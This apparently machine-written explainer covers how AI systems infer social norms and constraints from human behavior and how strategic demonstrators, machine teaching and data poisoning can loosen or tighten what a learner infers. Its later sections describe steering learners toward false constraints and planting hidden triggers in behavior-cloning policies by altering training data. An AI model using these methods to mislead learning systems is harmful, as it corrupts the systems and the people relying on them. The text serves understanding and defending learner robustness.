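# How people can shape the norms an AI infers by acting strategically

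## How an AI infers norms from behavior

Norm inference is the task of working out which actions a community permits, forbids or requires by watching what its members do. People do this when they start a new job or visit a foreign country. Engineers want machines to do it too, because many of the rules that a household robot or a self-driving car must follow are unwritten and hard to code. Such a system learns from the behavior of the people around it, so people who know this can change what it infers by acting differently. How much they can change depends on how the system makes its inferences.

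*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) begins with a newcomer in a cafeteria in a foreign country. There is a rack for used trays at the far end of the room, but no sign explains it. One diner carries a tray across the room to the rack, perhaps because that diner likes tidying up, or perhaps because custom requires it. A second diner leaves a tray on the table and walks out, which makes a rule seem less likely. Then a third diner loudly scolds the second, and a rule seems likely again.

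### Norms, habits and evidence

In the AI version of this scene, the newcomer is a *learner*, a system that infers norms from observed behavior. The diners are *demonstrators*, whether or not they mean to teach, and each stretch of their behavior that the learner records is a *demonstration*. A *norm* is a shared rule that classifies behavior as permitted, forbidden or required in a given situation. A *constraint* expresses a prohibition formally, as a set of states or actions that the learner treats as off limits.

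What people commonly do can differ from what they think one ought to do, and a camera records only what they do. If every diner sits near the heater in January, that is a regularity, or descriptive norm, and nobody would scold a newcomer for sitting by the door. An injunctive norm is a rule about what people ought to do. Tan and Ong study how people infer injunctive norms and set descriptive norms aside, since a learner can observe those directly in the data. Behavior is better evidence of an injunctive norm when it requires effort or sacrifice. A *sanction*, a visible response of disapproval or punishment after a violation, is better evidence still.

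Most of the methods below weigh such evidence by Bayes' rule or a similar rule. The learner starts with a *prior*, the probability it gives to a norm before seeing any evidence, and ends with a *posterior*, the probability it gives to the norm afterwards. The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable an observation is if the norm holds than if it does not.

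Suppose the newcomer starts out 50 percent confident that there is a norm, and believes that 80 percent of diners would return their trays under a norm but only 20 percent would without one. Seeing a returned tray, which has a likelihood ratio of 4, raises her confidence to 80 percent. If she then sees an abandoned tray, which has a ratio of one quarter, her confidence falls back to 50 percent. A *violation rate* is how often a learner expects people to break a norm that exists, and hers is 20 percent. If it were zero, a single abandoned tray would permanently rule out the norm for her.

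People seem to attribute behavior partly to what someone wants and partly to what they think the rules demand, a division that AI researchers also rely on. Tan and Ong showed 200 US participants two illustrated stories, one about returning a tray and one about dropping litter, in which somebody broke a possible norm and an onlooker either objected or kept quiet. In both stories, participants' belief in the norm fell after the violation and rose again if the onlooker objected. A Bayesian model in which both norms and desires drive behavior matched their judgments closely, with correlations of 0.94 for the tray and 0.93 for the litter. The correlations were only 0.38 and 0.46 for a model with norms but no desires. These results support the division, although the participants were judging short stories and their judgments varied a good deal from person to person.

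### From rewards to constraints

The older way of learning from behavior, *inverse reinforcement learning*, considers only what the agent wants. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward, a number that scores each action, and the system searches for the behavior that earns the most. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behavior and infers the goals or rewards that would explain it. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) traces the idea to Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work on control systems and to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who brought it into machine learning in 2000. The main difficulty is that infinitely many rewards can explain the same behavior, including a reward of zero for everything, under which any behavior is optimal.

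Some norms are also hard to express as rewards. In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) simulated a care robot that should help a patient only if the patient's latest signal was one of consent. Standard inverse reinforcement learning ties rewards to the present situation, which no longer included the signal once it had passed. In each of 500 trials, the resulting robot did the wrong thing on 30 to 70 percent of time steps. Kasenberg et al. concede that adding the patient's last signal to the robot's description of the world would fix this, but they reply that a designer who knew which piece of history to add would already be close to knowing the norm.

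A different remedy keeps the reward simple and puts the rules into separate constraints. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a cartoon of two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker way to the goal, but an experienced traveler takes the upper one because a lion sits on the lower. A learner that knows travelers want to arrive quickly can infer from this choice that the lower bridge is off limits, even without knowing about the lion.

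The conclusion depends on the learner being right about what the traveler wants, since someone who prefers the view from the upper bridge would make the same detour. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), these methods usually remove the ambiguity by treating the reward as known and inferring only the constraints. This makes the problem solvable, but the learner can then mistake any private motive the reward omits for a prohibition.

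### Finding the most likely constraint

Scobee and Sastry turned this reasoning into a procedure that most later work builds on. The procedure starts with a *nominal model*, which describes the environment and people's goal but omits the unknown constraints. Their example is a general model of cars that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road never exceeds 100 km/h, because of a speed limit, and never accelerates above 4 m/s², because of its engine. The procedure treats both gaps as constraints, so even at this stage it cannot distinguish what a driver ought not to do from what the car is unable to do.

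The nominal model then predicts what an unconstrained person would do. Following earlier work by Brian Ziebart and colleagues, the probability of a path grows exponentially with its reward:

P(path) = exp(β × R(path)) / Z

Here R is the total reward along the path, and Z is the sum of the same exponentials over every possible path, which makes the probabilities add up to one. β measures how closely people stick to the best path. When β is zero they move at random, and as it grows they approach perfect optimization. Any path that breaks a constraint has probability zero.

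In the two-bridge example, suppose the quick route has a reward of −1, the slow route −3, and β is 1. With no constraint, the formula predicts that 88 percent of travelers use the quick bridge and 12 percent the slow one. With a constraint on the quick bridge, all of them use the slow one. Seeing one traveler take the slow bridge is therefore about 8.4 times as probable with the constraint as without it, and seeing two travelers do so is about 70 times as probable. These ratios grow as the slow route's reward falls further below the quick route's.

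In general, the probability of seeing N independent demonstrations under a constraint C is the product of their exponentiated rewards divided by Z(C) to the power N. If any demonstration breaks C, this probability is zero. Otherwise, because the rewards of the demonstrations are fixed, C affects the probability only through Z(C). The more predicted behavior C rules out, the smaller Z(C) becomes and the more probable the demonstrations are. The learner starts with no preference among constraints, so it picks the one that rules out the largest share of predicted behavior without ruling out any demonstration.

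Taken literally, this rule leads to the absurd conclusion that everything nobody happened to do is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering only small constraints, each covering one state, one action or one feature of the environment. Their algorithm adds constraints one at a time, choosing the one that removes the most remaining probability, and stops when the next addition would barely improve the match between predicted and observed behavior. They prove that this shortcut always eliminates at least about 63 percent of the probability that the best combination of the same number of constraints would eliminate. In practice, setting the stopping threshold too low produces many false constraints, particularly with fewer than ten demonstrations.

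In a simulated test on a nine-by-nine grid with 100 demonstrations, the algorithm correctly found constraints of all three types but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom right corner, so hardly anyone would have made that move even if it were allowed, and its absence carried no information. In general, the method can detect bans only on things people would otherwise have done.

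Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, after estimating the reward from walks through the empty space. The algorithm detected the obstacle, though not all of it, and marked three places as forbidden where there was nothing to avoid. It made these errors even though none of the volunteers was trying to mislead it. Scobee and Sastry state that the strictest condition of their method is that no demonstration may violate any constraint the learner is meant to find.

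### Where constraint learning stands in 2026

Later researchers relaxed several of these limits. Anwar and colleagues replaced the search over individual grid cells with a neural network that classifies situations as allowed or not, which lets the approach handle the continuous movements of simulated robots. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) dropped the assumption that all demonstrators want the same thing. Its method sorts unlabeled demonstrations into groups, estimates each group's preferences, and looks for constraints that help explain everybody's behavior at once. Under this method, if only hikers avoid a tile, that is a matter of taste, but if cyclists avoid it too, it may be off limits.

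They tested it on a small grid world with 20 simulated walkers, half of whom preferred grass and half rocks, and none of whom could enter water. On a five-by-five grid, the mean squared error of the inferred constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a 2021 successor to the Scobee and Sastry method and 0.36 for the method of Anwar and colleagues. Over 50 runs, *precision*, the share of inferred rules that are real, averaged 0.87, and *recall*, the share of real rules that the learner finds, averaged 0.96. Grouping the walkers contributed little to these scores, since a version that assumed a single set of preferences reached 0.86 and 0.94 on the same data.

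The method still placed false constraints on harmless tiles that neither type of walker had reason to visit. An engineer must also specify the number of groups in advance, and the method handles only hard constraints, which nobody breaks. Liu and colleagues contrast these with soft constraints, which permit some breaches as long as the average cost stays under a limit. In practice, speed limits and many other human norms look more like soft constraints.

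Demonstrations don't determine how an AI should treat behavior that nobody showed, so its designers have to choose. Liu and colleagues describe a very cautious method, by David Lindner and others, that restricts the AI to mixtures of what demonstrators did and treats everything else as unsafe. The method doesn't require knowing anyone's reward, but it can perform badly on tasks that require new behavior.

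### Learning the norms that a group shares

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) describe a learner that assumes everyone around it follows the same norms while pursuing their own goals. This assumption lets the learner combine its observations of the whole group and treat behavior that goes against a person's own interest as a sign of a norm.

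The setting is a simulated world adapted from Melting Pot, a DeepMind suite of multi-agent games. Agents gather apples, which grow back more slowly as the river gets dirtier, so everyone benefits if someone cleans the river and no one picks the orchards bare. A norm in this world is a function that takes the history of an agent's behavior and returns 0 for compliance or 1 for violation. A prohibition bars certain effects at all times, such as stepping onto an apple patch in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30 percent polluted must clean it within 20 steps.

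After each step the learner updates its belief in each candidate norm separately:

new belief ∝ P(observed actions, if this norm alone holds) × old belief

To find how likely an action is under a norm, the learner calculates how valuable each action would be to an agent who obeys the norm. It assumes that the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. The agent loses 1 point for breaking a prohibition, the same amount it gains by eating an apple. Other things equal, a prohibition therefore makes an action about 2.7 times less likely, but still possible. A violation lowers the learner's confidence in the norm, but that confidence can recover, unlike under Scobee and Sastry's all-or-nothing rule.

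The learner considered 68 candidate norms (31 prohibitions and 37 obligations), each with a prior of 0.05, and adopted a norm once its posterior reached 0.95. This required evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of at least 361. In the main experiment, repeated 13 times, one learner watched three experienced agents, a cleaner, a farmer and an "egalitarian", for 300 steps. Earlier systems that learned norms by trial and error, without a model of other agents, had needed millions of steps.

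With five norms in force, watching more behavior helped the learner find more of the real norms, but it also led to a larger share of the adopted norms being false. Between a quarter of the way through and the end, recall rose from 0.25 to 0.83 and precision fell from 0.47 to 0.32. By the end, the learner had adopted about 13 norms, about four of which were real.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan examined the runs and found two reasons the learner "over-learned". The first was what they call accidentally fulfilled prohibitions. For instance, the learner concluded that nobody may move while the river is more than 55 percent dirty. The agents cleaned the river regularly enough that it never got that dirty, so the learner never saw anyone break the supposed rule. The second was overlap among the candidate norms. A duty to clean the river at 30 percent pollution implies a duty to clean it at 40 percent.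 Because the learner judged each norm as if it were the only one, it counted behavior that one rule already explained as evidence for the other too.

Believing in a redundant version of a real duty is a mostly harmless error, so a precision of 0.32 somewhat overstates the problem. Inventing a ban on moving is more serious, and it results from how the model defines its target. The learner's prior is about which rules all agents will comply with almost all the time. An accidental regularity fits that description as well as a real norm does, so the learner again cannot distinguish "people never do this" from "people ought not to do this".

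The learner also underestimated a real norm, which obliged the farmer to pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer often failed to pay because this meant chasing the cleaner around the map. The learner treated these failures as evidence that no such norm existed, and after 300 steps its average confidence in the obligation was only 0.4.

Learners can then reinforce each other's mistaken beliefs, because each acts on what it believes while the others watch. In one experiment, three learners with no experienced agents among them tried out norms in proportion to their confidence in them. The group converged on shared rules, many of them useless, such as a ban on moving while facing east. The experiments did not include sanctions, but sanctions might have helped the learners tell real norms from accidental patterns, as the scolding did in the cafeteria. Researchers have since begun to test whether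 language models can learn arbitrary community rules from behavior, for example with the benchmark *NormGym* (2026).

### What these learners assume about the people they watch

Every method described so far assumes a model of how demonstrators choose their actions. In Scobee and Sastry's formula, the probability of a path depends only on its reward and the constraints, not on what an observer might conclude from it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner assumes that other agents know the norms for certain and plan to comply with them. They acknowledge that this may be inaccurate because other agents may also be unsure of the norms. They also suggest that agents might punish violations to shape what others believe about the norms, but leave this to future work. Liu and colleagues list rivalry between agents among the open problems of constraint inference, but their example is drivers who compete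 for space in heavy traffic without considering any machine that may be learning from them.

*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) shows the assumption most clearly. It proves a short lemma that if an expert's path is the best the rules allow, any alternative that would have earned more must break a rule at some point. The method makes small random changes to the expert's actions in a learned simulation and treats the variants that score higher as examples of forbidden behavior. On four simulated mazes, the overlap between the region it marked as unsafe and the true unsafe region averaged 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.43 for the main earlier method. The paper says the lemma's conditions are unlikely to hold exactly in practice, but the results suggest that approximate optimality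 is good enough when the experts are sincere.

The lemma gives no such protection when a demonstrator also cares about what the learner will believe, because that person may turn down the better path for a reason outside the reward function. One commuter might take the slow bridge because of the lion, while another takes it so that a watching machine will mark the quick one as closed. Both leave the same record, and a constraint learner of this kind, given only that record and the same reward function, will reach the same conclusion about both.

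## Sincere, teaching and strategic demonstrators

The commuter who avoids the lion is a *sincere demonstrator*, who pursues their own goals within the norms and ignores what the learner will conclude. The commuter who wants the quick bridge marked as closed is a *strategic demonstrator*, who acts to lead the learner to a conclusion that serves the demonstrator, whether or not it is true. A *teaching demonstrator* acts to help the learner reach the truth. For example, a local who knows about the lion might walk up to the quick bridge, stop and turn away so that the machine can work out that something is wrong with the bridge.

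A simple model makes the differences exact. Suppose people give each possible demonstration a score and tend to choose the one that scores highest:

Sincere: score = own reward

Teaching: score = own reward + κ × (learner's belief in the truth)

Strategic: score = own reward + κ × (learner's belief in the target)

The target is whatever the demonstrator wants the learner to conclude, and κ is how much they care about that relative to their own immediate reward. The sincere and teaching versions follow the literal and pedagogic demonstrators in Milli and Dragan's *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019). The strategic version changes only one term. It is similar to a model in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), in which each person balances immediate reward against the reward they expect later from the robot they are training.

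If the target happens to be true, the teaching and strategic scores are the same, and the teacher and the strategic demonstrator behave the same way. If the truth were different, only the teacher would change the lesson.

### Three conditions and some hard cases

A demonstrator is strategic when they know or suspect that a learner is watching, believe that their behavior can change what it concludes, and would sometimes prefer a different conclusion from the one its designer wants. Someone who doesn't suspect that a learner is watching can mislead it only by accident, and someone who can't influence its conclusions gains nothing by changing their behavior for it. A demonstrator who always wants the same conclusion as the designer is a teacher, not a strategic demonstrator.

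There is good evidence that people change their behavior just because they know it will train an AI. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing. The researchers told some participants that their decisions would train an AI to play the game. According to Washington University in St. Louis, where the three work, each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants, who played for $1 to $6. Those who thought they were training an AI were consistently more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money.

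These participants were teaching if the designer wanted a fair AI, but acting strategically if the designer wanted one that plays as people ordinarily do. They kept insisting on fairness after the researchers told them the training had ended. By then they no longer believed they had any influence, so their behavior was no longer strategic, although nobody could have seen the difference in the data.

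A driver might speed down the same street every day but slow to the limit whenever a car covered in sensors is nearby. If he slows because he thinks the car might report him, he is pursuing his own goals without caring what any machine learns. By the definition he is sincere at that moment, even though his behavior near the car is a poor sample of his driving. If he slows so that self-driving cars will learn to keep to the limit and he can overtake them easily, he is strategic. If he slows because he wants them to learn the real limit and drive safely, he is teaching. The recording is the same in all three cases, and the learner gets the right rule from it but underestimates how often people break that rule.

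A reformer who openly breaks a bad rule is harder to classify. Suppose a resident objects to a park's ban on ball games and plays there every afternoon in full view of a maintenance robot that is learning the park's rules. If her audience is the park committee, she is an ordinary rule-breaker, whom the robot has to account for with its violation rate. She is not strategic toward the robot, and she is not sincere either, because a sincere demonstrator stays within the norms. If she wants the robot to conclude that no ban exists, she is strategic, but her openness may work against her, because each time a warden tells her off, the robot sees a sanction, which is evidence that the ban is real.

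She might also succeed in getting the ban lifted. A norm consists partly of what people do and expect of each other, so a demonstrator can sometimes change the norm itself as well as the AI's belief about it, whereas walking past the quick bridge cannot remove the lion. The sensible test for calling her strategic is whether she intends to create a false belief about the rule in force at the time. Even if she does, she is not necessarily in the wrong, because the designer's interest may be worse than hers.

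### How people act when they teach

People change their behavior in systematic ways when they know that someone will learn from it. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compared people who were only doing a task with people who were also showing it to somebody else. The first experiment used a grid with three possible goals. A player could reach a goal in the top right corner by going right and then up, or up and then right. Both routes are equally long, but a player who goes right first might be heading for the bottom right goal. Among 59 people, those showing a partner where the goal was took the less ambiguous route on an average of 1.82 trials out of 3, compared with 1.05 for those just trying to get there. They did this even though arriving at the goal would have revealed it anyway.

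The second experiment is closer to learning a set of prohibitions. Players crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 10 points. White tiles were always safe, while orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be either safe or dangerous, which gives eight possible sets of rules. Players lost 2 points for stepping on a dangerous tile. All the players knew the rules. Half of them earned points only for their own path. The researchers told the other half that another person would watch their path and then cross a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus.

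The players who were showing took detours that wouldn't help someone who only wanted to reach the goal. They visited a greater variety of safe colors and stayed on colored tiles when white ones were available. They also returned to earlier tiles an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the other players, and often looped between two safe colors. Ho and colleagues gave both sets of paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that demonstrators are just doing the task. The algorithm recovered the true rewards more accurately from the showing paths.

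So people with no training can roughly predict what an observer will infer and adjust their behavior accordingly, which is the skill a strategic demonstrator needs. The experiment is weaker evidence about how well they would use that skill to deceive. It paid players to help the observer, and the teachers lost no points by taking detours over safe tiles, whereas a person who misleads a learner usually has to do something they would rather not do.

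### Mistaking one kind for another

A learner that knows it is watching a teacher can draw stronger conclusions, because it can also learn from what the teacher chose not to do. Milli and Dragan asked what happens if the learner is wrong about whether the person is teaching. In their example, a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement and has to find out from one walk whether they may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a sincere walker is equally likely to use either, while a teaching walker always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is off limits, both keep to the pavement.

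Suppose the robot is 50 percent confident that there is a ban, and then sees somebody walk on the pavement. If it assumes that the walker is sincere, its confidence rises to 67 percent. If it assumes that the walker is teaching, its confidence rises to 100 percent, since a teacher would have used the grass if that were allowed. When there is no ban, a robot that mistakes a sincere walker for a teacher will therefore conclude half of the time that there is one. Mistaking a teacher for a sincere walker is a milder error, because the robot still draws the right conclusion, but with too little confidence.

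Milli and Dragan proved that this asymmetry is general. Write H₀ for the sincere human and R₀ for the robot that responds best to her. H₁ is a teaching human, who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does. R₁ is the robot that responds best to H₁. U is the payoff, which human and robot share. It might be the accuracy of the robot's inference or the value of what the robot does afterwards. In any such game,

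U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes one line per inequality:

- U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best response to the teaching human.
- U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because the teaching human improves on the sincere one when the robot is R₀.
- U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best response to the sincere human.

Therefore, a robot that wrongly assumes a teacher is sincere does at least as well as a robot that wrongly assumes a sincere person is teaching. The proof requires only that people do no worse by teaching than by acting sincerely, so they don't have to be very good teachers.

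Milli and Dragan tested this on real people by reanalyzing the colored-tile data, which Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 participants. Each robot watched a path and guessed which of the eight sets of rules was true. As predicted, the robot that assumed teaching did significantly worse with sincere people than the robot that assumed sincerity did with teachers. Contrary to the theory, the robot that assumed sincerity did slightly better than the other robot even when people were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant.

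One reason is that people who try to teach do so unevenly. Only 70 percent of the people in the teaching group fit the teaching model better than the sincere model. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 percent, while the other robot's accuracy hardly changed. That drop is too small to explain the whole result, so people must also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

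Giving the robot a more realistic model of people did not help. Milli and Dragan showed that a model can predict behavior better and still be worse for inferring the rules behind it, because the extra accuracy may come from details that do not distinguish one rule from another. Likewise, when people act strategically, a designer who checks only how well the learner predicts their movements may not notice that it is inferring the wrong rules.

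### When the two sides want different things

All of this assumes that the human and the robot share a payoff. Suppose instead that a neighbor wants the robot to keep people off the grass, whatever the real rule is. The first and last steps still hold when U is the robot's own payoff, because they concern only how well the robot responds to a given human. The middle step, that the robot benefits when the human adjusts her behavior to it, fails. The neighbor adjusts her behavior to improve her own payoff, and this can lower the robot's.

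For the grass example, the table gives the average squared gap between the robot's belief and the truth after one walk, assuming a ban is as likely as not. A perfect score is 0, and a robot that ignored the walk and stayed at 50 percent would score 0.25.

| Walker | Robot assumes sincerity | Robot assumes teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Sincere | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Strategic, always on the pavement | 0.28 | 0.50 |

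Both robots do worse after watching the neighbor than if they had seen nothing. Assuming sincerity is still the smaller mistake in this example, but the theorem no longer guarantees that. The error also grows with repetition. After five pavement walks, the robot that assumes sincerity is 97 percent sure of a ban, because a sincere walker who was free to use the grass would keep to the pavement all five times only once in 32 times. A robot that knew about the neighbor's plan would stay at 50 percent and learn nothing from her, which is the best it could do. Some learning methods try to respond this way to demonstrators who may be strategic.

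Much of the theory nevertheless assumes shared payoffs. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) tells designers to expect users to depart from expert behavior in order to communicate the objective better. *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) studies the opposite extreme, a game in which whatever one side gains the other loses. Only one player knows the true objective, and that player can act to hide it. Most people whose behavior trains an AI fall somewhere in between, like the neighbor who agrees with the robot's designer about nearly everything except the lawn.

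The word "adversarial" in "adversarial inverse reinforcement learning" usually refers to a competition between two neural networks, not to hostile demonstrators. In this well-known training method, presented by Fu, Luo and Levine in 2017, a generator produces behavior and a discriminator is trained to distinguish it from human demonstrations. As the generator's behavior becomes harder to distinguish from the humans' behavior, the discriminator comes to contain an estimate of the reward that the humans were pursuing. Both networks are part of the learner, which treats the demonstrations as sincere.

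Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the same phrase for a real conflict, but in their case the learner is the adversary. In their example, a target tries to work out a radar's strategy, and the radar deliberately chooses suboptimal responses so that the target reconstructs the strategy badly. The radar is a strategic demonstrator with an easy goal, since almost any wrong conclusion will do, whereas leading a learner to one particular wrong conclusion takes more planning.

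### Teaching with the fewest demonstrations

The mathematics of that planning comes from research on helpful teachers. *Machine teaching* means choosing the smallest or best set of examples that leads a learner to a chosen conclusion, when the teacher knows how the learner learns. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2019) worked out how to do this for a learner that infers rewards from behavior. They describe each location by features, such as its color, and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of those features. The learner has to find the weight vector w.

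Every choice that the learner sees rules out some weights. If a competent person takes action a in situation s, then a must be at least as good as every alternative b:

w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

Here μ(s, a) measures how much of each feature the person can expect to encounter after taking action a and behaving optimally from then on, with later steps counting for less. If there are only two weights, each possible w is a point in a plane, and the inequality rules out every point on one side of a straight line through the origin. With more weights, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and the remaining region is called a half-space. The region that satisfies all the inequalities contains every reward that would explain the behavior.

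Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a grid of two rows and three columns. The goal is in the top left corner, the cell next to it in the top middle is gray, and the other four are white. Each step counts for 90 percent as much as the one before. A walker in the top right corner can go straight through the gray cell to the goal in two moves, or around it along the bottom row in four. If she goes around, the detour must be at least as good as the direct route:

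w_white × (1 + 0.9² + 0.9³) ≥ w_gray, that is, 2.539 × w_white ≥ w_gray

Her walk also shows that white cells have a negative reward or none, since otherwise she would linger on them. Together, the two constraints imply that the penalty for entering the gray cell is at least 2.539 times the penalty for entering a white one. No other demonstration of the same policy would narrow the possible rewards further. A walk that starts in the bottom middle cell, directly below the gray one, is much less informative. From there the routes through the gray cell and around it are equally long, so choosing the white route shows only that gray is no better than white.

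In larger problems no single walk makes all the cuts. Brown and Niekum's algorithm first computes every cut that the complete policy implies and drops the redundant ones. It then lists the available demonstrations and repeatedly adds the one that makes the most of the missing cuts, until none are missing. This is a greedy solution to what computer scientists call the set cover problem. It usually comes close to the smallest possible number of demonstrations but does not always reach it.

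On 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight features each, the algorithm needed about 17 demonstrated choices on average. A learner given those choices acted wrongly in fewer than 1 percent of cells. The best version of an earlier method stopped after about eight choices, which left the learner acting wrongly in 19 percent of cells. Researchers still use these half-spaces. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), for instance, uses them to choose examples that teach people how a robot will behave.

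These results show how much a few well-chosen actions can influence a learner, but they depend on the strong assumptions that the teacher knows how the learner works and that the learner treats every demonstration as free of errors. Brown and Niekum also built a learner that expects informative demonstrations and looks for a reward under which the examples seem both optimal and well chosen. It learned faster from a good teacher in a simulated ball-sorting task. Like the robot that assumes teaching, it draws conclusions from what the demonstrator left out, so a demonstrator who is not really teaching would probably mislead it more. Brown and Niekum leave malicious demonstrations to future work.

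### The same optimization with a false target

The algorithm doesn't require the target to be true. Suppose the gray cell is harmless, and entering any cell loses 1 point. A strategic walker who wants the learner to avoid the gray cell starts in the top right corner and walks around it. With later steps discounted, she loses about 3.4 points instead of 1.9. The learner makes the same cut as before and infers that entering gray loses at least 2.539 times as many points as entering white. The true weights are equal, so they lie on the discarded side of the line. If the learner assumes that demonstrations contain no errors, this one walk permanently rules out the true weights.

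*Data poisoning* means adding or altering training data so that a model learns what the attacker wants. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, showed that it has the same structure as machine teaching, with the attacker in place of the teacher. The attacker chooses a data set D to minimize

distance(model learned from D, target model) + effort(D)

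subject to limits on what the attacker is able to change. A teacher sets the target to the truth and counts effort as the number of examples. A poisoner sets it to a falsehood and counts effort as the size of the changes, since small changes are harder to notice. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) likewise describes poisoning as machine teaching by an attacker.

Mei and Zhu tried this on three simple statistical models. With data on 1,600 wines, the attack made a model predict quality almost entirely from alcohol content. With 4,601 emails, it made a spam filter ignore the word "credit", which had been a useful sign of spam. In both cases, it took roughly 30 to 40 percent less effort than a cruder attack with the same result.

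The last test used a century of records from Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, which show the lake spending fewer days frozen each year as the climate warms. Mei and Zhu looked for the easiest way to hide this trend. When their measure of effort penalized large changes heavily, the best attack altered every year a little. When it added up the sizes of the changes, the best attack made a single large change, to a year at the end of the series. Both attacks produced a flat trend line. Someone looking for signs of manipulation would therefore need some idea of how the attacker measures effort.

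The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that the optimization is much harder for neural networks, though researchers had by then managed targeted attacks on image classifiers trained from scratch. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) applied poisoning to systems that learn by copying demonstrations. Altering about 2.3 percent of the training data was enough to plant a strong hidden trigger that made the system perform badly. In these experiments, as in Mei and Zhu's, the attacker edits the data directly, so the results indicate how sensitive learners are but probably overestimate what a person could achieve just by behaving differently.

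### What real behavior cannot teach

Someone who poisons a dataset can insert any record, but a demonstrator can show only behavior she can carry out. In *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019) studied a teacher who picks each demonstration after seeing what the learner currently does. If the teacher could make up an ideal demonstration, it could move the learner to the target in one step. However, the teacher may show only paths that its own policy produces, and these usually push the learner in a slightly wrong direction. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that the teacher still succeeds quickly if the available paths are varied enough to keep those deviations small, but the proof gives no guarantee otherwise. A strategic demonstrator has somewhat more freedom because she can depart from the policy that suits her best,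 but she can still do only what is physically possible and must bear the consequences of her actions.

The surroundings limit how severe a rule she can convey. In the six-cell grid, the longest sensible detour shows that gray is at least 2.539 times as costly as white. That detour fits a mild dislike as well as an absolute ban, and repeating it would not raise the minimum. To show that gray is a hundred times as costly, she would need a place where avoiding it takes a far longer detour. A learner that already expects absolute bans, such as Scobee and Sastry's, might infer one anyway, but the severity would then come from the learner's assumptions and not from the walk.

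Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward uncertain. If the routes available there never differ in some feature, behavior there can't reveal that feature's weight, even though the feature may matter a great deal elsewhere. Their solution is to teach in several environments. In simulated grids, some with lava to avoid, their algorithm drew its demonstrations from four to six layouts on average, and the learner then acted almost perfectly in layouts it had never seen. When the same number of demonstrations were spread at random over the layouts, the learner made serious mistakes. The limits of a single environment are also an obstacle for a strategic demonstrator. Someone who always drives the same street can distort what a car learns about that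 street, but has little control over what it learns about motorways.

A demonstrator also controls only her own actions. In the cafeteria, the strongest evidence for the tray rule was a stranger's scolding. A diner who wanted to fake the rule would need an accomplice to do the scolding, while a data poisoner could add it to the record directly.

A strategic demonstrator also can't remove the evidence that other people's walks give the learner. Suppose one person walks around the gray cell from the top right corner and another walks straight through it. A learner that treats both walks as free of errors must find penalties that make both routes optimal. This is possible only if the penalty for gray is exactly 2.539 times the penalty for white, so the learner concludes that the two routes are equally good. A learner that allows for mistakes would take into account how many people took each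 route, so the effect of one strategic walker depends on how many sincere ones it also observes.

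## How behavior loosens or tightens the inferred constraints

*Loosening* is behavior that makes a learner infer fewer or weaker constraints than actually hold, and *tightening* is behavior that makes it infer more or stronger ones. Both require shifting the odds the learner assigns to a constraint. The following hypothetical example uses invented numbers to show how far a single action can shift those odds.

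A delivery robot must learn whether it may cut through a hospital ward or has to take the longer corridor around it. There is no sign, so the robot watches what people do. If the hospital allows cutting through, 80 percent of people do it and the other 20 percent walk around for their own reasons. The robot starts with a 1 percent prior probability that the hospital bans cutting through, or odds of 1 to 99.

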